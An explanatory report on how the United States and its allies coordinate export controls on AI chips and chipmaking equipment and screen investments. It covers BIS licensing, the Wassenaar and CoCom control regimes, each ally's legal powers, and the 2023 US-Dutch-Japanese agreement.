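# Allied coordination of AI export controls and foreign investment screening

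## What export controls and investment screening are, and why governments coordinate them

Export controls are rules that bar firms from sending certain goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. Investment screening is government review of cross-border investments for national security risks. Governments use both to keep military technology, and civilian technology with military uses, away from rivals. Since 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, with China as the main target, and has pressed its allies to do the same.

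Chips are dual-use items, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. An AI chip is a processor powerful enough to train or run large AI models, which makes it subject to export control. No country makes these chips alone. During the Cold War, Western governments agreed common lists of restricted goods through a committee called CoCom. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia, and adds to its lists of arms and dual-use items only by consensus. Adding one item can take up to three years, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The United States began its chip controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement.

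### How a licence works

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on dual-use items. An exporter works out whether its product, its customer or the customer's plans mean it needs a licence. If so, it applies to BIS for one. BIS follows the timetable in its *Part 750*, the chapter of the export regulations on licence processing.

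Within nine days of registering an application, BIS must approve it, announce that it intends to refuse, return it, or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval (with or without conditions) or denial, and a department that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection. Disagreements go up through three interagency bodies and can reach the President. The whole process is limited to 90 days, excluding time officials spend checking the buyer or consulting another government under an agreement that requires it. After notice of an intended refusal, the applicant has 20 days to respond, and once the refusal is final, it has 45 days to appeal. A licence covers only the items, use and parties in the application, and BIS can revoke it without notice.

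An applicant's chances of getting a license depend largely on the review policy that BIS announces in advance. Under a "presumption of denial" the applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case" review leaves the outcome open. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable AI chips for customers in China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must fall below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The new policy applies only to exports from the United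 States, so the presumption of denial still holds for the same chip shipped to China from a third country.

### Four kinds of export control

CSIS divides the American chip controls into four kinds, according to what triggers the licence requirement.

List-based controls depend on the item. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List that describes goods by their technical characteristics, and in October 2022 it added an entry for high-performance chips. A chip that meets the description needs a licence for China whether the buyer is a hospital or an arms laboratory. Sellers can respond by designing chips just below the technical threshold, as Nvidia did. BIS judged the new chips nearly as good for training AI models and widened the entry in October 2023. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the licence requirement also covers companies outside China whose headquarters or ultimate parent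 is in China, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

End-user controls depend on who the customer is. The Entity List is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. An interagency committee adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Imposed on 36 Entities* describes one batch of additions, which included many large Chinese developers, makers and sellers of AI chips with ties to the military. A listed firm may still try to buy through an unlisted affiliate. BIS wrote a rule to cover affiliates in September 2025 and suspended it that November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. The wider problem is diversion, the movement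 of a controlled good to a buyer or country for which it had no licence.

End-use controls depend on what the customer will do with the product. Since October 2022 an exporter has needed a licence to supply even an unlisted item, such as an ordinary pump, if it knows the item will help make advanced chips at a factory in China. Advanced chips were originally defined as logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below, and flash storage with 128 layers or more, but BIS has since revised these thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a newer control, in force since 19 November 2026, which requires a licence for AI chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, wherever the data centre is.

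Service controls restrict people's work, even when the goods themselves are not controlled. An American engineer who repairs a foreign-made etching machine at an advanced Chinese chip factory needs a licence, even if the machine contains nothing American. Servicing covers repairs, spare parts, software updates and engineering support for machines the customer already has. A chip factory cannot run its machines for long without servicing.

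These export controls would be easy to avoid if they covered only goods shipped from the United States, so the foreign direct product rule extends them to goods that firms make abroad with American technology, software or components.

### The October 2022 controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used all four kinds together in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which began to take effect on 7 October 2022. BIS gave military and human rights reasons, arguing that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. It added that China's policy of merging civilian and military research had made older controls less useful, because exporters could no longer tell which purchases would serve a weapons programme. The rule therefore controls a whole class of chips instead of only sales with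 a known military purpose. This also blocks purely civilian purchases, and much of the later dispute with allies is over how wide the class should be.

Besides chips, the rule covered the machines used to print, etch, coat and inspect them, and supplies for any Chinese supercomputer capable of 100 quadrillion double-precision calculations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including several national supercomputing centres. It reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, but promised case-by-case review for factories in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries. Until April 2023, a temporary licence let companies keep assembling and testing chips in China for customers elsewhere.

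No ally had adopted matching rules at that point. BIS said in the rule that it would replace its own controls with shared ones if an international control group later listed the same items. An American official told Reuters at the time that the unilateral controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us" (quoted by CSIS).

### Inbound and outbound investment screening

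A licence requirement applies when goods or knowledge move, but an investment can change who controls them without any shipment. Suppose a foreign chipmaker cannot get a licence to import a toolmaker's designs, and buys the toolmaker instead. It now owns the designs, the laboratory and the test data, and it employs the engineers. Officials have no export to refuse, because nothing has left the country. The new owner would still need a licence to send controlled drawings home, but it can redirect research, choose suppliers, rotate its own staff through the site and absorb know-how that is not on any control list. The October 2022 rule left a similar gap because its new licence requirement for advanced chip technology did not apply to "deemed exports", the regulators' term for releasing technology to a foreign national inside the country.

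Inbound screening addresses this problem by letting a government review a foreign investment in a domestic company and approve it, attach conditions or prohibit it. Conditions might bar the new owner from particular sites, data or board decisions. In the European Union, each member state decides its own cases, and a cooperation mechanism lets the other states and the European Commission receive notice of them and comment.

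Outbound screening is a government's review or prohibition of investments that its residents make abroad. An investor can give a Chinese chip company money, contacts and management advice, which export licences do not cover. According to CSIS, the American programme followed reports that American firms were investing in Chinese AI companies already on the Entity List. President Biden ordered the programme in August 2023, and the Treasury's rule took effect on 2 January 2025.

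### Where the technology comes from

The consulting firm Accenture estimated that the inputs to a typical chip could cross borders 70 times or more before the product reaches the final customer, according to CSIS. A few countries carry out the production steps that are hardest to replace.

| Step | Main countries and firms |
|---|---|
| Chip design | United States (Nvidia, AMD) |
| Fabrication of advanced chips | Taiwan (TSMC); South Korea (Samsung) |
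| Memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung); United States (Micron) |
| Lithography | Netherlands (ASML); Japan (Nikon, Canon) |
| Other chipmaking equipment | United States (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA); Japan (Tokyo Electron) |
| Optics for lithography | Germany (Zeiss) |

The memory makers' most sensitive product is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data as fast as the chip needs it. Lithography machines use light to print circuits. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns, and only ASML supplies them. Immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, are the next most capable.

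### Why one country's ban leaks

Backfilling is when a supplier in one country replaces sales that another country has forbidden. In a hypothetical case, a buyer purchases 100 machines a year, 50 from country A, 30 from B and 20 from C. Each country sells its entire output to this buyer, and B and C can each raise output by half.

| | No controls | A stops alone | All three stop |
|---|---|---|---|
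| Sales by A | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Sales by B | 30 | 45 | 0 |
| Sales by C | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Machines the buyer receives | 100 | 75 | 0 |

If A stops selling alone, it loses 50 sales, but the buyer loses only 25 machines because B sells 15 more and C sells 10 more. If all three stop, the buyer loses all 100 machines and A still loses 50 sales, so A has a strong reason to recruit the others. But B would lose 45 sales by joining, the 30 it already had and the 15 it could have taken from A, so its incentive to stay out is strongest once A has stopped.

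Real markets depart from this in both directions. No rival can supply EUV machines, so a Dutch refusal is enough by itself. But buyers may already have stockpiled DUV machines. The Dutch technology news site IO+ reports in *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have enough for three years of expansion. China also has its own toolmakers, which no agreement among the allies can bind, and a ban gives them customers.

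### What governments want from coordination

American officials' first aim is to slow the growth of a rival's military and AI capability. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said in December 2023 that the United States was a couple of years ahead of China in AI and chip design and would not let China catch up. An ally can share this aim but still want narrower controls.

Preventing backfilling is a means to that end, but it has become a policy aim in its own right. The clearest case is the MATCH Act, a US bill from April 2026 that would give allies a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, describes its purpose as stopping Chinese companies from turning to foreign suppliers for equipment that American firms may not sell them.

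Zhang adds that the bill is also meant to ensure fair competition between equipment makers. In the example above, A's toolmakers lose sales and see half of them go to B and C, so they will naturally ask for the same ban everywhere. The Dutch government and other critics of the bill also want equal terms, but they compare what each country gives up rather than how each toolmaker is treated. Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, reports the Dutch government's view that the bill goes too far and would hurt European industry. According to Zhang, ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 percent in 2025. Critics cited by IO+ note that Nvidia may still sell some advanced AI chips there.

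Security of supply means that a country's own industry keeps getting the chips, machines and materials it needs. This concern explains the conditions on H200 exports, which put American customers first. For allies, it is more often a reason for caution, because China can retaliate. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned publicly that Dutch alignment with Washington would have consequences. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) recounts that some policymakers and executives in Japan feared the 2023 controls would provoke Beijing and harm firms that depend on Chinese customers.

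### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First American controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China begin to take effect | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands issues a licence requirement for advanced chipmaking equipment; Japan announces controls on 23 types the same year | CSIS |
| October 2023 | The United States extends its controls to more chips and equipment | CSIS |
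| 2 December 2024 | The United States adds 140 companies to the Entity List and restricts HBM | CSIS |
| January 2025 | American outbound investment rule takes effect; BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule on worldwide access to AI chips | CSIS |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce new requirements of the AI Diffusion Rule | Greenberg Traurig |
| 15 January 2026 | H200-class chips for China move to case-by-case review | Bureau of Industry and Security |
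| April 2026 | Senators introduce the MATCH Act | Zhang |
| 19 November 2026 | American rule on remote access to AI chips takes effect, with licence requirements for five more countries | Morrison Foerster |
| 25 November 2026 | The Dutch foreign minister, in Beijing, says his government wants to stop the MATCH Act | Zhang |

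## International control lists and the legal powers of each ally

Allied governments can match their export controls by agreeing on a common list, or each can use its own law to control the same goods. Most allies built their export laws around common lists, and the Wassenaar Arrangement maintains the list that covers electronics and computers.

### How an item gets onto the Wassenaar list

The Wassenaar dual-use list has more than 1,000 items in nine categories. The Arrangement's secretariat in Vienna describes the bodies that revise it in a chapter of the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*. An addition takes four steps:

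1. A member government proposes an entry that describes the item by its technical characteristics. For a chip, this would include a performance threshold.
2. The Experts Group, where specialists from the member states discuss the lists, examines the wording. Other governments can make counter-proposals.
3. The Plenary, in which all 42 members sit, normally meets in December. It decides by consensus, so a single objection stops the entry.
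4. Each government writes the agreed entry into its own law and requires licences for the item.

Many proposals do not pass on the first attempt. A leaked American diplomatic cable, WikiLeaks' *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2009), describes a spring meeting where the Experts Group reviewed 53 national proposals and agreed on 15, ten of them American. The diplomats called this a record for a spring meeting.

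The Stockholm research institute SIPRI notes that the lists bind members politically but not legally. The founding text, reprinted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), also leaves members in full control of their own licences. If the Netherlands refused to license a machine from the more sensitive part of the list, and Japan approved an essentially identical sale within three years, Japan would have to tell the other members within 60 days, and preferably within 30. It would have no duty to refuse the sale, so the other members would learn about the backfilling but could not prevent it.

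### Why the procedure fails for AI chips

Russia joined before the Arrangement began work in 1996, and it can block any addition to the control lists. The European Commission, quoted by CSIS, complained that Russia had blocked "important controls on emerging technologies". Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, a 2026 article arguing for a new allied group, dates the vetoes from 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

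The members still make some changes to the lists. In 2022 they agreed new controls on supersonic flight technology and submarine motors, and updated the entry on high-performance computers. In December 2025 they revised entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes and dropped some temperature sensors, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The chair mentioned no change on AI chips or chipmaking equipment. Members can apparently still agree on routine revisions but not on contested ones. Their discussions are confidential, so outsiders can seldom check who objected to what.

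Even without Russia, Wassenaar's timetable would be a problem, because members can take up to three years to add an item. BIS had to widen its first entry for AI chips after only a year, when Wassenaar members could still have been negotiating the original threshold.

The Arrangement's founding text also bars it from targeting a particular country or bloc, or holding up genuine civilian trade, but the American controls name China and cover civilian buyers there. Members could in principle list AI chips for all destinations, and each could then refuse sales to China at its own discretion. But they could not write a shared presumption of denial for China into the Arrangement.

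### How CoCom worked

The United States and 16 allies used CoCom, the Cold War committee that preceded Wassenaar, to keep arms and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. They periodically reviewed common lists and coordinated their licensing. A member that wanted to sell a listed item needed an exception from the others, who could veto the sale. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, notes that Wassenaar members cannot veto each other's exports.

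CoCom was voluntary and informal, so the United States added its own pressure. In the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, known as the Battle Act, it threatened to end all military, economic and financial aid to any country that allowed controlled exports to the Soviet bloc.

The veto over proposed sales gave no protection against sales that exporters concealed, as in the best-known breach. In 1987 American intelligence found that Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, had been supplying the Soviet submarine programme with nine-axis machines for milling propellers, along with their software. The Norwegian firm Kongsberg had supplied the computer controllers. Under pressure from the United States and other allies, Japan substantially amended its export law and created an organisation called CISTEC to support its export control system.

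CoCom's members closed it on 31 March 1994 because they thought an East-West embargo was no longer suitable after the Cold War. They wanted a replacement open to former adversaries, and Russia joined the negotiations in September 1995. The founders of that replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, therefore deliberately chose to name no target and to give members no veto over exports, at a time when they saw Russia as a partner.

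### "Wassenaar minus one"

Since 2022, like-minded members have worked around the Russian veto by writing the same new entries into their national laws without waiting for the Plenary. Officials and analysts call this "Wassenaar minus one". Spain added quantum computers to its national list in 2023, and the Netherlands added chipmaking equipment the same year. France, Germany and Italy have also adopted their own controls. Britain and Canada added similar entries on quantum computing and other new technologies in 2024.

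This is quicker than Wassenaar, but it creates no common starting date, and a government that stays out has no duty to follow. It also works only where national law allows a government to control items that no international group has listed.

The European Union's common dual-use list, Annex I of Regulation 2021/821, combines the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement and three other international groups, which deal with nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile technology. When Russia vetoed an item at Wassenaar, that item therefore tended to stay off the European list too. The European Commission conceded in a white paper that it lacked the legal provisions to adopt uniform controls for the whole Union.

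In May 2024 EU ministers discussed a remedy. A key proposal, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, was a legal framework for adopting controls that the other Wassenaar members had agreed, even if Russia vetoed them. The ministers asked for further analysis of an act that would impose such controls temporarily. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) reported that Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, welcomed this as a step towards "one set of uniform EU controls".

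The Commission then used its existing power to update Annex I. On 8 September 2025 it added quantum technology, advanced computing circuits, and equipment for making and testing chips, including technologies on which Russia had blocked multilateral agreement, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). Exporting an item listed in Annex I requires a licence in every member state, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by shipping from a different EU country. National authorities still decide each application, so one government could approve an export that another would refuse.

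The Group of Seven (G7), whose members are the United States, Japan, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Italy, has no control list. Its members have tightened their national rules since 2022, but they coordinate case by case. The group also does not include the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan, which are all important suppliers in the chip industry.

Some American legislators want a permanent body instead. In late April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the STRIDE Act, which would require the State Department to agree with allies on shared objectives for chip-related exports. Just Security argues that the bill could lead to a "CoCom 2.0" of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, starting with chipmaking equipment. Such a group would exclude Russia and could name China as its target. Like "Wassenaar minus one", though, it would depend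 on what each member's law allows.

### What each ally can lawfully do

Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston examined these laws in their 2025 study for CSIS, using the four kinds of control described earlier: by item, by customer, by intended use and by service. They did not cover the United Kingdom, whose powers come mainly from its Export Control Order 2008 and EU rules it kept after leaving the Union. In the table, WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction.

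| Government | List-based controls | End-user controls | End-use controls | Service controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Annex I, binding on all members | None; sanctions need unanimity | WMD, military use in embargoed countries, cyber surveillance | WMD and some military uses |
| Netherlands | Annex I, plus national additions | None beyond sanctions | As EU | As EU |
| Germany | Annex I, plus national additions | None beyond sanctions | As EU | As EU |
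| Japan | International lists, plus national additions | List of organisations linked to WMD or certain military uses | WMD and some military uses | WMD |
| South Korea | International lists; since 2024 also items agreed in smaller groups | People and firms under UN sanctions | WMD | WMD |
| Taiwan | Lists based on the EU's, plus 12 categories of chipmaking equipment for China | Entity list, which includes Chinese chip firms | WMD | None in export law; other laws restrict engineers |
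| United Kingdom | International lists, plus national additions | No general equivalent of the Entity List; sanctions | WMD, and military use in embargoed countries and China | Technical help with WMD |

Every government in the table can control listed goods, and the individual countries have at least some room to go beyond the international lists. Their powers over customers, uses and services are much weaker than the American ones. The United States, for example, justifies its service controls by arguing that helping an advanced chip factory in China could support weapons of mass destruction, but the allies interpret their own weapons rules more narrowly.

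**The EU and its members.** Article 9 of Regulation 2021/821 lets a member state ban or require a licence for exports of items not listed in Annex I, for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch government cited Article 9 when it issued its licence requirement for chipmaking equipment in June 2023. Article 10 lets other member states require licences for the same items once the Commission has published the first state's control list. Allen and Goldston found that poor consultation and differences in national law hampered this in practice.

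Dutch and German controls apply in principle to every destination outside the EU, although German officials told CSIS that allies are effectively exempt from Germany's national additions. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, called her country's policy "country-neutral" in April 2023, but her officials could still consider the destination and the customer when deciding on a licence. Germany could openly target a single country only through sanctions, which all EU governments must approve.

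Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 requires licences for listed technology under Article 25 and for listed goods under Article 48. Article 48 also allows the government to control goods outside the international lists if it judges that exporting them would obstruct "the maintenance of international peace and security". Japan relied on this power for its 2023 controls on chipmaking equipment, and in January 2025 it announced plans to add 21 more items. That month it also added 42 organisations to its end-user list, which is still narrower than the American Entity List because it covers only links to weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses.

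**South Korea.** Until August 2024, the Foreign Trade Act allowed the government to control only items that the international groups had agreed to control. An amendment added items from "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which could include a deal among a few allies. A separate law on industrial technology requires companies to get the trade ministry's approval before exporting any of 76 listed technologies. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group quoted by CSIS, South Korea has used that law many times to stop transfers to China that would hurt Korean competitiveness.

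Taiwan belongs to none of the international groups but copies their lists. It is the only ally in the study whose rules on chipmaking equipment name China. In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to its entity list, so Taiwanese firms now need a licence to supply them. Three months earlier, Allen and Goldston had written that no ally had publicly placed end-user controls on Chinese AI and chip companies. Taiwan also reviews trips to China by people who work on its most sensitive technologies.

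Taiwan has since agreed to go further. Just Security reports that Article 5.2 of its trade agreement with the United States obliges it to write the American foreign direct product rule into its own regulations in return for better access to the American market. Malaysia and Cambodia promised in their own October 2025 trade agreements to align with American export controls and prevent backfilling.

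No ally in the study had a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. A Japanese case shows how companies can avoid export controls without such a rule. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. A World Bank analysis, cited by CSIS, found that Japanese companies responded by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries. This was legal because Japan's licence requirement did not cover what those subsidiaries made.

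### Can the Netherlands and Japan go beyond Wassenaar?

Two CSIS papers reach opposite conclusions on whether allies can control items outside the international lists. Allen and Goldston conclude that they generally can. Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter write in *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a 2026 paper on the MATCH Act, that the Dutch and Japanese governments "cannot apply unilateral controls" on items that Wassenaar does not cover.

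The legal texts support Allen and Goldston. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets member states control items not listed in Annex I, and Article 48 of Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act gives Japan a similar power. The Netherlands and Japan used these powers in 2023 to control equipment that was on no international list. The Wassenaar Arrangement does not prevent such controls, because its founding text leaves all measures to "national discretion".

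Benson and Linafelter argue more convincingly that neither country could simply join a small group with binding rules on DUV equipment. They expect that joining would require long and difficult legislation in both countries. A Dutch minister can already put a machine on the national list, but Dutch export law has no entity list for naming a Chinese chipmaker and no equivalent of the American rule on citizens who help advanced Chinese factories. The Netherlands would need new Dutch or European law to join a group that required its members to have these powers.

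### Power, staff and will

Some of the remaining gaps between American and allied controls have legal causes. For example, American diplomats cannot get a Dutch entity list by persuasion alone, because the Netherlands or the EU would first have to change its law.

Staffing is a separate limit, because governments need people to draft technical entries, assess applications and inspect exporters. The European Commission has no role in licensing or prosecution, so even a uniform EU list depends on the staff of 27 national authorities. Coordination also requires negotiators. Benson and Linafelter report that BIS has restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings and lost experienced staff.

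Other governments have the power to impose controls but hesitate to use it. South Korea could have joined a smaller group's controls from August 2024, but it had not adopted the Dutch and Japanese restrictions on chip technology by March 2025, when Allen and Goldston published. In 2022, roughly 60 percent of its chip exports went to customers in China, including foreign companies that assemble products there. In March 2024, Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked Germany to stop shipments of Zeiss optical components to China, and that Berlin was reluctant. Four months later, Germany used its existing law to control wafer inspection and etching equipment. Officials told CSIS that this was meant to align Germany with the American rules.

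The Netherlands shows how much a change in political will can achieve. For most of the 2010s, Dutch governments let advanced chipmaking technology flow to China. In 2019 the first Trump administration reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence about the dangers of China acquiring ASML's technology, and they imposed limited controls on its most advanced EUV machines. In an internal memo in October 2020, the Dutch defence ministry warned that continued exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO country would one day face advanced weapons. The ministry also noted that the United States, the country's most important security partner, had made "an emphatic appeal" against exporting EUV technology to China.

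## The 2023 agreement between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking machines

In late January 2023, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. The agreement is the main case of allies aligning their chip controls by negotiation, outside any international control group. The three governments published no text, so outsiders have had to infer its contents from interviews and the rules the Dutch and Japanese governments issued afterwards.

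### Why Washington acted first

American officials consulted their main allies before issuing the October 2022 controls, but did not wait for them to act. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, written a few weeks after the agreement, gives two reasons. Chinese chip companies expected controls and were buying equipment as fast as they could, so a long negotiation would have let them buy more. The United States also wanted to show its allies that it would not ask them to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself.

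The risk was that Dutch and Japanese firms would supply China with replacements for the equipment the United States had restricted. The October 2022 rule listed 11 types of advanced equipment that had no foreign substitute. CSIS judged that China would probably have needed decades to replace this equipment on its own, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

Before the American ban, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers had little reason to develop such products. They would have spent billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, to win a small and unprofitable share of markets that American firms dominated. The ban removed those competitors from China, so a Dutch or Japanese firm could now fund new products with Chinese sales and later use them to compete with American firms elsewhere. The United States would then have given up revenue and strengthened its rivals while barely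 slowing China's military technology. But developing new machines takes a while, so American diplomats had some time to negotiate.

The United States could not cut off China's supply of advanced lithography machines alone. In 2019, Dutch and Japanese companies together held more than 99 percent of the world market for steppers and scanners, the lithography machines that project circuit patterns onto wafers. The United States sought promises that both allies would stop selling China their most advanced lithography machines and would not supply substitutes for the American equipment that China could no longer buy.

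In December 2022 BIS added SMEE, China's leading lithography company, to the Entity List. CSIS thinks this probably helped win over the Netherlands and Japan, because SMEE would find it harder to obtain foreign light sources and mirrors, and therefore harder to take over the business ASML and Nikon gave up.

### What the three governments agreed

People familiar with the deal confirmed to CSIS that it included both promises. Some officials preferred to call it an "understanding" because they had not yet settled all the details.

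CSIS inferred that the allies had most likely agreed to restrict EUV and immersion DUV machines, but not older DUV machines. The Netherlands had already stopped licensing EUV machines for China in 2019, so a new agreement had to go further. In 2021 an American government commission on AI had recommended a presumption of denial for both EUV and immersion machines, to hold back Chinese production of chips at 16 nanometres and below, the threshold that BIS later used for logic chips. CSIS also thought the deal probably covered components for lithography machines, but was much less sure about expert services.

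Japan and the Netherlands wanted to keep the agreement secret because China has often used trade restrictions to punish other governments. Neither country named China as the target or mentioned an agreement with the United States when announcing its controls in March 2023, according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*. Yasutoshi Nishimura, then Japan's trade minister, said that his government did "not have one particular country in mind". The Dutch government later told the lower house of parliament that it had introduced its licence requirement independently and had not aimed it specifically at China.

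China recognised the agreement despite the allies' secrecy. Within days of the Japanese announcement, China's foreign minister told his Japanese counterpart that Japan "should not help a villain do evil". In April 2023 Chinese officials urged the three governments to formally notify the World Trade Organization of their plans. But the secrecy made it hard for the allies' own parliaments to judge the deal. In 2024 the Dutch MP Laurens Dassen asked whether the United States had promised anything in return for the closure of an important market to ASML. Reinette Klever, then the trade minister, declined to answer, citing confidentiality (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*, 2024).

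Some allied restraint is also unpublished, so the published rules understate how much the Netherlands was holding back. The Dutch rule contains no presumption of denial, but CSIS noted that the government could move certain applications from case-by-case review to such a presumption without telling the public. ASML's experience suggests that it did something similar. According to Mint's *US-China tech war*, the company's executives said in January 2024 that they did not expect licences that year to ship their most advanced immersion machines, the NXT:2000 and later models, to China.

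### Japan's list

According to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), Japan's trade ministry issued its rules on 23 May 2023, and they took effect on 23 July. The rules require export licences for 23 types of equipment, including machines for depositing and etching thin layers, heat treatment, cleaning, lithography, and inspecting photomasks, the patterned plates used in lithography. They directly affect products made by Tokyo Electron, Nikon, Screen and Advantest. They also cover programs designed for use with the newly listed items, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japanese government imposes additional controls on semiconductor related items* (2023).

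The licence requirement applies to every destination. Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reports that exporters can use a simpler process for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, but need individual permission for exports to China. Japan can therefore examine every order from China without naming it as a target. In January 2025, Japan announced plans to add to the list of controlled items.

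### The Dutch list and its extensions

Trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher announced the Dutch controls in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023 (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023). She said the controls were meant to prevent undesirable uses such as military deployment, avoid unwanted long-term dependence on other countries, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. Because Russia could block the same controls at Wassenaar, the government also drew up a national list. ASML had thought that parliament would need to pass new laws, but a ministerial order was enough.

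The order, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), appeared in the Dutch government gazette, the Staatscourant, on 30 June and took effect on 1 September. It covered lithography machines, some equipment for depositing or growing thin layers, the pellicles that protect EUV photomasks, and specially designed parts, software and technology. The government expected 24 licence applications at the start and about 20 a year after that.

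The order does not use the word "immersion". It identifies DUV machines by two measurements, the first of which is resolution, the smallest feature that a machine can print:

Resolution = 0.25 × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture of the lens

A machine needs a licence if its resolution is 45 nanometres or less and it meets the second test. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. With light of 193 nanometres, a machine reaches the 45-nanometre limit at an aperture of about 1.07. The aperture of a lens in air cannot exceed 1, but that of an immersion machine can, because there is liquid between the lens and the wafer. The limit therefore covers immersion machines but not dry ones.

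The second measurement is overlay, which is how accurately the machine aligns a new pattern with one already printed on the wafer. The 2023 order covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. Chinese factories need good overlay because they make advanced chips without EUV by exposing the same wafer several times, and the circuit fails if the exposures do not line up. This method costs more and yields fewer working chips, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

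The first Dutch order did not cover two older ASML immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. From late 2023 the United States required US licences to ship them to advanced Chinese factories. The Netherlands took over this licensing on 7 September 2024, the day after it published an amendment to its rules. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) added immersion machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres to the Dutch control list. The Dutch government expected nine extra licence applications at first and then five per year.

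The Dutch list grew again on 1 April 2025 under Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025). The regulation added more deposition and cleaning tools, machines that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller, and software for designing DUV photomasks. It also added equipment that raises the output of a listed lithography machine by at least 1 percent. Without this entry, a Chinese factory could have expanded production by upgrading its old machines.

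On 15 November 2025, the most advanced immersion machines moved from the Dutch list to the EU's common list, following the European Commission's September update. Immersion machines in the 1.50 to 2.40 nanometre range stayed on the national list, as did the inspection tools and output upgrades, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). By then, some of the Dutch controls had become EU-wide, as Schreinemacher had hoped in 2023.

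### How the three sets of rules compare

The American rules combine a list of machines with the end-use control on advanced factories. CSIS gives the example of SMIC. Under the October 2022 rule, its 28-nanometre factories could still buy general-purpose equipment, but its 14-nanometre factories could expect to be refused even that.

The Dutch and Japanese rules depend mainly on the machine.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
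|---|---|---|---|
| Machine types | Listed advanced equipment, plus any equipment for advanced factories | EUV; immersion DUV with overlay up to 2.40 nm; some deposition, cleaning and inspection tools | 23 types in 2023, including lithography, deposition, etching and cleaning |
| Destination | China named | Everywhere outside the EU | Everywhere, with a simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions |
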